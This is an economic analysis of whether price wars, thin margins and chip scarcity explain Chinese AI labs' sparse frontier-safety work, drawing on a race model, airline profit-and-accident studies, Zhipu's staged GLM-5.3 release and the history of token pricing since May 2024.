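# Price wars, thin margins and compute scarcity as limits on Chinese AI labs' safety spending

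## Chinese AI labs and what counts as frontier-safety work

Chinese companies develop some of the world's most capable large language models, the systems that run chatbots and coding assistants. They publish far less than the leading US companies about the severe risks of these models, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. One proposed explanation is that Chinese developers cannot afford safety work. Testing this explanation requires knowing who these companies are, where their money comes from, what counts as safety work, and how an outsider could tell how much of it a company does.

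### The nine developers

Nine companies lead the field. Four are tech giants that fund their models with money from older businesses. Alibaba, in Hangzhou, funds its Qwen models from online shopping and cloud computing. Tencent, in Shenzhen, funds its Hunyuan models from video games and the messaging app WeChat. ByteDance, the Beijing company behind TikTok, supports its chatbot Doubao with advertising revenue. Baidu, also in Beijing, funds its Ernie models from its search engine.

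The other five are start-ups that mainly build models. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, offers a free chatbot and sells developers cheap access to its models through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model that someone else runs. Its research money came from the trading revenue of High-Flyer, a hedge fund, according to the online *LLM History Series*, but by October 2026 the company had turned to outside investors. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reported a funding round of at least $12 billion, backed by Tencent. Zhipu, in Beijing, also known as Z.ai, sells its GLM models to businesses and programmers and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax, in Shanghai, sells consumer apps for chat and video as well as API access, and listed in Hong Kong the same month. Moonshot, in Beijing, sells subscriptions and API access to its Kimi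 models and relies on private investment, some of it from Alibaba. StepFun, in Shanghai, supplies models that handle text, images and speech, and its investors include Tencent and Shanghai state funds.

The giants' money also reaches the start-ups. The difference is that the giants have other businesses to fall back on when their models lose money.

Most of the nine labs release at least some of their models with open weights, which means that they publish the trained parameters and anyone can download, run and modify the model. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) recounts that even Baidu, whose chief executive had long praised closed models, opened its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. The paper also connects the labs' release habits to their resources. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have tighter limits on money and compute (the chips and chip time needed to train and run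 models), and each concentrates on one flagship model. Alibaba has its own cloud to draw on and maintains whole families of models in many sizes. If a lack of resources is what limits safety work, Alibaba should do more of it than Moonshot.

### Frontier safety and content security

Frontier safety means work on severe risks from the most capable models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, has a similar scope. It covers only "emerging risks" that arise at the frontier of what AI can do, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons and loss of human control, and leaves matters such as bias, privacy and copyright to other bodies.

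Frontier-safety work includes dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can help with serious harm or evade human control. It also includes alignment research, which aims to make models pursue what their developers intend, and interpretability research, which studies how models work internally. Some companies also publish safety frameworks, documents that set out how they will manage risks as their models grow stronger; Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies worldwide that published or updated one in 2025. Protecting model weights against theft also counts, but Chinese labs that plan to publish their weights have little reason to guard them after release. A lack of spending on weight security at an open-weight lab is therefore not necessarily a sign of neglect.

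Content security is the work of keeping a model's output within Chinese law, especially on politically sensitive topics. Every developer with a public chatbot in China must do it because regulators require testing before launch. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", so a company's announced *anquan* team may do content security, frontier-safety work, or both.

Two tests show how different the two kinds of work are. To find out whether a model could help someone grow or alter a dangerous virus, evaluators ask it about practical problems, such as why a laboratory procedure failed, and compare its answers with those of trained virologists. Or they give the model to novices and measure how much further they get than novices who have only a search engine. The evaluators often use a version of the model that does not refuse such questions, because they want to learn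 what the model can do and because a user with the open weights can train the refusals away. A high score indicates greater risk. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models with additional safeguards because, after such tests, they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

When a question is about the suppression of the Tiananmen protests in 1989, evaluators check what the finished product will tell the public. The model passes if it declines to answer or keeps to the official line, regardless of whether it could describe the events accurately. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* describes an outside test of the results of such work. The testers put open-ended questions about politics, law and history to four Chinese models. For each model, they tested both the version on Hugging Face,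 a model-sharing website blocked in China, and the version that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had approved for the home market. They tested both because some of the censorship is done by keyword filters around the Chinese service, which don't apply when someone downloads the model.

A model can pass the political test and do alarmingly well on the virology test. The tests also require different staff. The political test needs people who know the regulator's lists and can write filters and thousands of sample questions, while the virology test needs biologists, as well as engineers who can push a model to the limit of its abilities. Some work fits both categories. A model that refuses to explain how to make a bomb complies with Chinese law and also prevents a harm that frontier-safety researchers worry about. Refusal tests in biology are similar, and The Cognitive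 Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with Brian Tse, mentions one that outsiders ran on DeepSeek's models. Tse heads Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that studies AI safety and advises Chinese labs on it. A sensible rule is to count a test as frontier safety when the harm is severe and grows with the model's ability, even if the test also satisfies a law.

### Four measures of safety effort

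Outsiders can measure a lab's frontier-safety work by its publications, staff, spending or compute. For the last three, they can also calculate a safety share, the fraction of the lab's total that goes to frontier safety. These shares can differ. A lab might assign 5% of its researchers and 1% of its chips to frontier safety, so a reported safety share is not very informative unless the writer says which resource it covers.

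Publications are the easiest safety work to count. They include research papers, safety frameworks and test results in the system card (the document that describes a new model at its release). Counting them misses any work a lab keeps private. When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, the system card did not mention any safety tests before release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* concluded that the company did not appear to have run any, but acknowledged that it might have run them and chosen not to share the results.

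The count also excludes tests by third parties. In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Chinese government, published safety and security evaluations of nine models from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated nine of the 15 as medium risk and two as high risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* adds that most of the results CAICT reports are anonymous, so readers often cannot attribute them to a particular company. Some precautions also don't produce the kind of document that researchers count. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, listed a staged release of GLM-5.3, a Zhipu model, among its topics in September 2026. Releasing a model in stages may reduce a company's sales without adding a paper to its record.

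Counting papers can also overstate a lab's safety work. A paper that a doctoral student wrote with a company co-author counts as much as one that took ten engineers a year, so a lab can raise its total while spending little.

Staff numbers are a better guide to a lab's priorities, because good researchers are scarce and assigning them to safety takes them off other work. But job titles make these numbers hard to interpret. Concordia AI's newsletter reported on a new safety department at ByteDance in October 2026. The department's name doesn't show how many of its members will study loss of control and how many will deal with banned content, fraud or the protection of minors. Headcounts also miss engineers on model teams who spend one day a week on alignment but don't have "safety" in their job titles.

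Spending would be the most direct evidence on the economic question, but it is the hardest of the four to find. Listed companies publish accounts but usually report research and development as one sum, and a private company such as DeepSeek need not publish accounts at all. The same sum also generally pays for more researchers in Beijing than in San Francisco. Funding for independent safety research in China is also hard to trace. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) found only broad totals, including an estimate that donors gave 14.6 billion yuan to scientific research of every kind in 2023. No one had separated out the part for AI safety, which Nick Corvino, an essayist cited in the article, put at "basically no money".

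Compute matters because many safety experiments need it. A team testing a training method has to train models, using chips that the rest of the lab also wants. But a compute figure leaves out work that relies more on people than machines, such as a biologist spending a week probing a chatbot by hand. The figure also depends on how the lab classifies its work. Training a model to follow instructions faithfully makes it both safer and easier to sell, so the lab could count the chip hours as safety or product work.

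Most Chinese labs do not disclose how many people, how much money or how much compute they assign to frontier safety. For most of the nine labs, published output is therefore the only available measure. It measures how much a lab discloses, and a lab may disclose little for reasons unrelated to its budget.

### The gap and the economic explanation

On that measure the nine companies do poorly. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of the 857 models they released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The count appears to include safety evaluations of any kind. If so, the share of models with a published dangerous-capability evaluation is at most 3.6% and probably lower. There is no equivalent count for US companies, so the figure can't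 be used to compare the two groups. The AI Safety Index, in which the US nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, offers a rough comparison. In December 2025 it placed its three Chinese entrants well below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Chinese frontier-safety research outside the companies has meanwhile grown fast. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a Concordia AI report, counted nearly 15 technical papers on frontier safety a month over the preceding half-year. The number was about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes, which cites later work by Concordia AI. Conference deadlines can inflate these two later figures, which each cover a single month, but they cannot fully explain a near-fourfold rise in about two years. Of the 28 research groups that Concordia AI now considers most important, 20 are at universities. China evidently has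 people who can do frontier-safety research, and the shortage of published work is largely at the companies that build the strongest models.

According to the economic explanation, a price war, free models and heavy losses leave the companies little money beyond what they need to survive, and US export controls leave them too few advanced chips. They therefore use what they have to keep pace with rivals and go without safety work, which brings in no revenue soon and which no customer insists on.

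Chinese labs do face scarcity, at least of chips. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole Chinese industry as building around limits on compute. It is harder to say whether scarcity explains the missing safety work, because other causes would leave the same thin record. For example, the host of The Cognitive Revolution concluded from his interview with Tse that Chinese developers think less about the arrival of human-level AI than American ones do and more about practical applications. A lab with that outlook might run few tests for loss of control even if it were rich.

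Whether scarcity limits Chinese AI labs' safety work matters to governments now deciding on export controls and to investors now considering funding rounds as large as DeepSeek's. If it does, more money and chips would lead to more safety work, but otherwise they would lead only to stronger models.

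## The argument from scarcity, premise by premise

The scarcity explanation rests on four premises:

1. Chinese labs are short of money and chips.
2. Frontier-safety work costs enough for the shortage to matter.
3. A lab that is short of resources cuts this work before other work.
4. A lab with more resources would do more of it.

The first three premises would together explain the thin record, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. A lab might drop its safety tests in a bad year and then, when money comes in, spend all of it on a bigger model.

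The first premise has good support, at least when Chinese labs are compared with US labs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) put Anthropic's 2025 spending on compute at more than ten times that of MiniMax and Zhipu combined. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that even Alibaba's Lin Junyang, speaking as technical lead of the Qwen models, called compute the biggest disadvantage against US labs. But this gap doesn't show that Chinese labs have too little compute to run safety tests.

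On the second premise, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that a company like OpenAI could run serious dangerous-capability evaluations for about $25 million. He expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so the tests would add about 0.1% to that cost. The same tests would add 10% to the cost of a $250 million model, so a fixed testing cost takes a larger share of a smaller lab's budget. People at AI labs also told Alexander that the main burden would be complexity and staff.

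The third premise is plausible partly because safety tests can delay a launch. China Economic Review reported that of the 31 Chinese models with published safety results in the SemiAnalysis count, only nine had published them by launch. A lab that tests after launch still pays for the test but doesn't delay the product. That pattern would fit labs that are short of time, although some may have tested early and published late.

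### How a lab divides its chips

A simple economic model shows how the third and fourth premises could hold or fail. In it, a lab divides a fixed stock of resources between frontier safety work and capability work, which makes its models stronger. The lab adds to safety until the value of one more unit equals its opportunity cost, which is the unit's value in capability work. Value here means value to the lab, including reputation, legal risk and the founders' own convictions. Harm to strangers counts only as far as the lab cares about it or has to pay for it.

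Suppose a lab allocates its compute in blocks of 1,000 chips for a month. The first block of capability work is worth 12 to the lab, the second 11, the third 10, and so on. The first block of safety work is worth 7, the second 5 and the third 3.

A poor lab with five blocks of compute spends none on safety work, because its fifth block is worth 8 in capability work and only 7 in safety. A rich lab with ten blocks puts eight into capability work and two into safety, because its second safety block is worth 5 and a ninth capability block would be worth only 4. The poor lab does no safety work because its compute is scarce, and it would do some if it had more chips.

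Now suppose that the first block of safety is worth only 0.5. The poor lab again buys none, and the rich lab buys none either, because its tenth block is still worth 3 in capability work. The poor lab behaves the same way in both examples, so an outsider can't tell from a poor lab's lack of safety work whether it would do any if it had more resources. The outsider has to look at rich labs, or at a lab whose resources change.

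Suppose a lab has a budget of *B* units and spends *s* of them on safety. Let *W′*(*s*) be the value of one more unit of safety work and *V′*(*B* − *s*) the value of one more unit of capability work. The lab chooses *s* so that *W′*(*s*) = *V′*(*B* − *s*), but it spends nothing on safety if even the first unit would be worth more in capability work, that is, if *W′*(0) < *V′*(*B*). If returns diminish for both kinds of work, a lab that already spends something on safety will spend more when its budget grows. Only part of the increase will go to safety, so safety's share of the budget can fall even as safety spending grows.

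The decision also depends on how much compute a test needs. If a test needs only a tenth of a block and is worth 2 to the lab with less compute, that lab should run it, because it would give up only about 0.8 in capability work. If the lab skips the test, it must value the test at less than 0.8. Skipping tests that need little compute is therefore evidence about a lab's priorities, which is why the argument depends so heavily on the second premise. If Alexander's estimate is roughly right for the evaluations that need less compute, scarcity is a weak reason for leaving them out.

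The model takes the value of capability work as given, but competition can change it. If strong rivals make every block of capability work worth 5 more, the rich lab's tenth block is worth 8, so the lab buys no safety either.

### A race without budgets

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) attributes underinvestment in safety to competition alone. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and none faces a budget limit. The drawback of safety work is that it slows a team down.

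Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A larger μ makes the race depend more on capability and less on cutting corners.

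Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can gain by changing its safety level alone. When teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, a team that lowers *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it runs ε more risk, an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1.

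With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If there are two teams and their enmity, *e*, is halved to 0.5, both choose complete safety.

The risk rises as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams with μ = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give no risk when nobody knows any team's capability, 33% when each team knows only its own, and about 42% when everyone knows everyone's. In the last case, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, so it cuts corners when a rival is close. Chinese labs that publish their weights are closer to this case than to the first, because rivals can measure their capabilities quite precisely. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Then only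 weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

In such a race, if funding raised every team's capability by the same amount, the gaps between them would stay the same and so would their safety levels. If the funding went to the runner-up instead, the leader's margin would shrink and the leader would take fewer precautions. The fourth premise would then be wrong, which should worry anyone who hopes to improve safety by funding a lab that is behind.

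Armstrong and colleagues did not test their theory on data, and they assumed a single race with one decisive prize. Labs that compete for coding customers month after month can lose a round and keep competing, which should weaken the incentive to gamble. It still holds, though, that a lab that neglects safety is not necessarily short of money.

### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines offer a better test of whether scarcity itself makes companies less careful, because they publish accounts and can't easily hide an accident. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She tested whether an airline had more accidents after a less profitable year, allowing for flight length, experience, foreign routes, Alaskan conditions and the general improvement in safety over time.

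Rose found that an operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating expenses) 7.6 percentage points higher went with 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures. The estimate was imprecise, but it became larger and firmer when Rose compared each airline only with itself over time. This counts against the idea that the link exists only because good managers produce both profits and safety.

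The effect was two to three times as large among the smallest airlines in Rose's sample, while the six largest showed no clear effect. Accidents are so rare that she couldn't rule out chance as the cause of this difference. She also studied incidents, which are hazards that stop short of an accident and are far more common. Between 1981 and 1986, one extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines. Large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable. Rose suggested that large airlines might have easier access to finance, or that Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) inspectors might hold them to a steadier standard.

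Most later studies also link lower profits to more accidents. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, found the same relationship in a longer run of data. Wang, Hofer and Dresner (2013), in *Financial condition, safety investment and accident propensity in the US airline industry*, called the earlier statistical evidence limited, and got stronger results by treating safety spending as the link between an airline's finances and its accidents. *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives*, which covers 372 airlines in 70 countries, also links profits to fewer accidents.

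A study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 complicates this argument. Madsen found that accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. An accident became 7% less likely for every 10% that results departed from the target in either direction. On this account, the risk is greatest when a small saving could determine whether a company meets its target, and a company far below its target has less reason to cut its safety budget. A Chinese start-up with enormous losses might therefore face less of this pressure than a listed one about to report its first profit.

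US airlines also offer a parallel to China's price war, because deregulation in 1978 exposed them to price competition. Rose found no rise in accident risk afterwards. Raghavan and Rhoades agree with Rose about profits, but they found that accidents per departure increased across the industry as a whole after 1978.

The airline evidence supports the third premise for companies that already have reasons to care about safety. Passengers, staff and insurers can all punish a careless airline, and the FAA sets minimum standards. Airlines therefore fit the first case in the model of the lab's choice, where safety has some value to the company and a shortage reduces spending on it. Nobody has shown that AI labs fit that case too. If someone uses a downloaded model in a cyberattack, the victims may never have been its developer's customers, and it may be hard to establish which model helped. Also,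 a fairly large swing in profits changed accidents by only 7%, while the difference in published safety work between Chinese and leading US labs is far larger. Rose's result for big airlines is only suggestive for tech giants, and if FAA inspectors kept the big airlines steady, we can learn little from it about giants that face no similar inspection.

### Spare money and good works

Management researchers have addressed the fourth premise more directly by studying whether companies with slack (resources beyond what they need to survive and keep up) spend more on their obligations to society. In *The Corporate Social Performance-Financial Performance Link*, Waddock and Graves (1997) compared the 1989 profits of 469 large US companies with their 1990 social ratings.

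The ratings came from KLD, an investment research firm that graded each company in eight areas, including employee relations, the environment, product safety and quality, and nuclear power. Waddock and Graves combined the eight grades into one index, using weights from three experts. They then estimated how the index varied with the previous year's profits, controlling for company size, debt and industry.

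More profitable companies had better ratings. The link was strongest when profit was measured as a share of assets, and weaker when it was measured as a share of sales or shareholders' equity. Even the strongest link was modest, with a company one standard deviation more profitable than average scoring about a fifth of a standard deviation higher on the index. Profits, size, debt and industry together accounted for only about 11% of the differences in companies' ratings.

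Waddock and Graves also tested the reverse and found that better ratings in 1990 went with higher profits in 1991 on two of their three measures. They concluded that slack might fund good conduct and that good conduct might be part of good management. They couldn't exclude "posturing", in which managers do just enough to look responsible. The same doubt applies to any lab that publishes a safety paper shortly before it sells shares.

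The finding has not held up well. Zhao and Murrell (2016), in *Revisiting the corporate social performance-financial performance link*, repeated the analysis with more companies and years and concluded that the original results might not generalise. Melo (2012), in *Slack-resources hypothesis*, did find that financial success came before better social performance at 624 US companies between 2001 and 2007, but only in some areas, such as product issues. So a newly rich lab could spend its slack resources on content security or child protection, which regulators and customers notice, and still run no tests for loss of control.

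### A lab that became rich

Zhipu is the closest thing so far to a direct test of the fourth premise. In July 2026, a few months after its stock-market listing, it raised about $4 billion in a new share sale. That same month, its co-founder Tang Jie told staff in a letter that the company would put long-term research ahead of quick sales. According to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026), he named safety governance as one of four technical priorities and singled out interpretability. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) reports that Tang promised resources "on the order of ten billion" for it, presumably in yuan (about $1.5 billion).

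In August Zhipu announced the staged release of GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking abilities. It offered the model on its own services first and planned to publish the weights only after security partners had tested it. Zhipu's blog post indicated a gap of about two weeks, a small but real sacrifice for a company that competes through open weights.

This sequence is what we would expect if scarcity were the explanation, and it is the best evidence for the fourth premise. But it is still weak, because it rests on a promise from Tang, and Zhipu has broken safety promises before. It signed a set of international commitments in Seoul in 2024, and an independent tracker found no evidence by the February 2025 deadline that it had carried out any of the five main parts. Zhipu was poorer then, so either scarcity or indifference could explain that failure.

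The larger difficulty is that other things changed along with Zhipu's budget. Inferential Gap also points to growing evidence of dangerous abilities, some of it from Zhipu's own coding agents, and this evidence probably raised the company's legal and reputational risks. In the allocation model's terms, safety work may have become more valuable to Zhipu at the same time as its budget grew, and either change could explain the new spending. Hiring for interpretability roles would at least show that the promise was serious. DeepSeek's new funding round should provide a second case.

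The predictions below concern the amount of frontier-safety work a lab does, measured in staff, money or compute. The last row is about publications.

| Explanation | Rich lab | Poor lab | Lab that becomes rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scarcity:** the lab values safety work but can't spare the resources | Does a substantial amount | Runs only the cheapest tests | Does clearly more |
| **Low value:** the lab sees little benefit in safety work | Does little | Does little and skips even cheap tests | Spends the money on stronger models |
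| **Race:** precautions cost the lab its place | Does little unless it has a clear lead | Does little | Does more only if it pulls ahead of its rivals |
| **Secrecy:** the lab does the work but keeps it private | Publishes little | Publishes little | Publishes no more than before |

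## The price war since May 2024 and what it did to revenue per token

People who claim that Chinese labs are short of money usually cite their low prices. Developers pay for a model by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word, and in May 2024 Chinese companies cut the price of a million tokens to almost nothing. A price cut shrinks a lab's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, only if the price falls faster than that cost.

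### The cuts of May 2024

DeepSeek started the price war on 6 May 2024 with its V2 model. It charged 1 yuan per million tokens of input, the text a customer sends, and 2 yuan per million tokens of output, the text the model writes. Baidu was then charging 120 yuan for Ernie 4.0, according to KrASIA. Zhipu responded on 11 May by cutting the price of its GLM-3-Turbo model from 5 yuan to 1.

ByteDance came next, pricing Doubao Pro at 0.8 yuan per million tokens, which it said was 99% below the industry average for business customers (Lim, 2024, *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up*). On 21 May Alibaba cut Qwen-Long from 20 yuan to 0.5, and about four hours later Baidu made two lighter models, Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite, free. Tencent and the speech-technology company iFlytek joined on 22 May. Tencent made its smallest Hunyuan model free and cut the price of Hunyuan-Pro by 70% (Zheng,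 2024, *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War*). iFlytek also made a light model free, but charged the equivalent of 21 yuan per million tokens for its best one.

Suppose a customer sends a billion input tokens to a model, which is about 750 million English words.

| Model | Yuan per million input tokens | Bill for a billion input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.0 | 120 | 120,000 yuan |
| iFlytek Spark 3.5 Max | 21 | 21,000 yuan |
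| Qwen-Long, before the cut | 20 | 20,000 yuan |
| GLM-3-Turbo, before the cut | 5 | 5,000 yuan |
| DeepSeek-V2; GLM-3-Turbo, after the cut | 1 | 1,000 yuan |
| Doubao Pro | 0.8 | 800 yuan |
| Qwen-Long, after the cut | 0.5 | 500 yuan |
| Ernie Speed, Ernie Lite | 0 | 0 yuan |

The first row assumes that Baidu's 120 yuan applied to input as well as output. After its cut, Alibaba had to sell 40 times as many Qwen-Long tokens to earn the same revenue. The models in the table differ in ability, so someone who needed Ernie 4.0 could not simply switch to Ernie Lite.

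The tech giants had little model revenue to lose. Caixin Global's *Chinese Tech Giants Bet Big on AI to Boost Cloud Business* (2024) put AI models at 6.9% of Baidu's cloud revenue in the first quarter of 2024, or roughly 320 million yuan. Cheap models could also bring in customers for the giants' other cloud services, which start-ups did not have. Lee Kai-fu, head of the start-up 01.AI, refused to cut the price of his Yi-Large model from 20 yuan, arguing that a price war hurts everyone in it. Moonshot tried letting users leave tips. Zhang Junlin, a research head at the social network Weibo, told Zheng's newspaper that companies had to follow each other's cuts because their models had become so alike.

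### Why DeepSeek-V2 was cheap to run

DeepSeek could charge so little partly because V2 needed little computation per token. The model has 236 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token. V2 is instead a mixture of experts, in which much of the network is divided into blocks called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The other experts aren't used for that token, so the chips do far less arithmetic.

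V2 also saves memory. Each new token a model writes depends on all the earlier ones, so the model stores intermediate results for each token in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. Long conversations make this cache large, and the memory it takes up limits how many customers a chip can serve at once. V2 compresses the cache, so more customers can share a chip and its cost.

DeepSeek has since taken both techniques much further. Its V4.1 Flash, released in September 2026 (DeepSeek, 2026), has 552 billion parameters but uses only 8 billion for each input token and 16 billion for each output token. A dense model of that size would need about 35 times as much arithmetic to generate an output token. V4.1 Flash's cache also uses a quarter as much fast memory as its predecessor's. Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out AI chips, puts the cache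 at 890 bytes per token, so a conversation of a million tokens needs less than a gigabyte. The guide estimates that a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has about 130 gigabytes free after loading the model. If all of that went to the cache, the server could hold about 146 such conversations at once, compared with 36 if each conversation's cache were four times as large.

These savings depend on having many customers. The server must hold all 552 billion parameters in memory even though each token uses only a small fraction of them, so it costs about as much to run for one customer as for a hundred. A low price can therefore reduce the cost per token by attracting enough traffic to keep the servers busy. KrASIA reported in 2024 that High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, could earn a gross margin of more than 70% on its servers, but only at peak use.

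SemiAnalysis argues that a provider's price per token results from its choices about how to serve the model. For example, processing more requests together lowers the cost of each token but makes customers wait longer for answers. So some of DeepSeek's price advantage may come from slower service.

### DeepSeek's account of its serving costs

In March 2025 DeepSeek published figures that allow a rough check on whether its prices covered its costs. They describe 24 hours of traffic for two later models, V3 and R1. According to The Decoder, the models processed 608 billion input tokens and produced 168 billion output tokens. More than half of the input (56.3%) came from a cache of text that the system had already processed, which saved a good deal of computing. DeepSeek used 226.75 servers on average, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips, and assumed that a chip costs $2 an hour to rent:

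226.75 servers × 8 chips × 24 hours × $2 = $87,072

If every customer had paid R1's list prices, DeepSeek would have taken in $562,027 and made a theoretical profit of $474,955. *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential*, in The News International, takes its percentage from dividing that profit by cost. Gross margin is instead a share of revenue, and would be 84.5% on the same figures.

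DeepSeek said that its actual revenue was substantially lower. V3 cost customers less than R1, and, as Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* noted, the company charged for only some of its services. Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek’s ‘Theoretical’ Profit Margins Are Just That* (2025) welcomed the openness but stressed that the profit was only potential. The cost figure also leaves out training, research and salaries.

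Even so, DeepSeek needed to collect only 15.5% of the theoretical revenue to pay for the chips. At V2's May 2024 prices of 1 yuan for input and 2 for output, the same traffic would have earned 944,000 yuan (about $130,000), still about 50% more than the chips cost. This case is hypothetical, because V3 and R1 are larger than V2 and DeepSeek had since improved its software, but it shows that a price of 1 yuan need not mean a loss.

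DeepSeek's rivals might well have lost money at V2's prices. A company with costs per token twice DeepSeek's would have lost about $44,000 a day on this traffic. The price war was therefore hardest on less efficient labs that had to match DeepSeek's prices.

### Rises and cuts in 2025 and 2026

Prices kept falling in 2025. In February Baidu announced that its chatbot would be free, and in March it priced Ernie 4.5 at a hundredth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, according to *价格战在中国大模型行业结束了，但成本战才刚开始*, an article on the end of the price war from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体.

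CAICT, the state research institute, combines each model's prices into one figure. Its average for Chinese models rose from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026, as reported in 凤凰网科技's *一天烧掉500万亿词元，价格还涨了近一倍* (2026). By June 2026 Chinese customers were using about 500 trillion tokens a day, nearly four times as many as in the previous December. Revenue growth can't be calculated by multiplying the two increases, because CAICT averages the list prices at which companies launch their models, and much of the traffic goes to the cheapest ones.

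Zhipu raised its API prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026, and its chief executive, Zhang Peng, said use had still grown fourfold. Tencent raised one of its Hunyuan prices by 463%. In June ByteDance introduced paid tiers for the professional version of Doubao, at 68, 200 and 500 yuan a month. *大模型Token定价权之争白热化* (钟, 2026) reports these rises and cites Goldman Sachs, which attributed the shift to strong demand and tight computing capacity. Higher costs probably also contributed. The rent for an Nvidia H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

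Prices at the cheap end of the market were still falling. DeepSeek launched V4 in April 2026, and the developer-software company Apidog listed the larger version, V4-Pro, at $3.48 per million output tokens. DeepSeek later lowered that to $0.87. *DeepSeek V4 Pushes China’s AI Rivals to Slash Prices* (Jungco, 2026) reported that the phone maker Xiaomi cut the price of its MiMo-V2.5 model by up to 99%, and the model's weekly use on the marketplace OpenRouter rose more than tenfold. MiniMax sought steadier income by selling subscriptions as well as tokens, at about $7 to $69 a month.

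Then in August DeepSeek, the best-known discounter, raised V4-Pro's output price at peak hours from $0.87 to $3.96, above even the launch price, and the smaller V4-Flash's from $0.28 to $1.32. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, adds that both models cost half as much off-peak. DeepSeek, which had run short of capacity earlier that month, said it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably" and hoped to move customers to quieter hours.

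DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, seems to have thought he could charge more. 未尽研究's *国产模型涨价，美国模型降价，token价值规律* (2026) describes leaked notes of an internal meeting at which he said that doubling the price would not noticeably reduce use and that a further cut would not increase it much. If he was right, DeepSeek chose to give up revenue, and its low prices in the spring are poor evidence that competition had left it without money.

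In September DeepSeek cut prices again, though not to their earlier level. V4.1 Flash costs 1 yuan for input and 4 yuan for output off-peak, and twice that at peak hours, according to TechNode (2026). The off-peak output price is $0.60, slightly below V4-Flash's price after the August rise but more than double its July price. DeepSeek also planned to move all V4-Pro customers to the new model, then dropped the plan and kept V4-Pro at its August prices. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续* (刘, 2026) treats the September cut as a sign that the price war was continuing.

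Five Chinese companies released new models between 15 and 24 October, and only Moonshot charged less than before. Its Kimi K3 had been the most expensive Chinese model since July, at 100 yuan per million output tokens. The new K3.1 Pro costs 13 yuan per million input tokens and 68 yuan per million output tokens. 中国基金报's *最低三折卖Token！大模型厂商，首次卷向“双11”* (2026) reported that Zhipu, MiniMax and Alibaba offered some subscriptions at half price for the Singles' Day sales on 11 November, but these were promotions to reach small customers.

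The October releases competed on the cost of completing a task, which can fall while the price per token stays the same. The first version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash used about 89,000 output tokens per task in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. The October update gave shorter answers, and the cost of a task fell from $0.40 to $0.26. DeepSeek's revenue per token didn't change, but it earned about a third less for the same work.

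### Chinese and US prices compared

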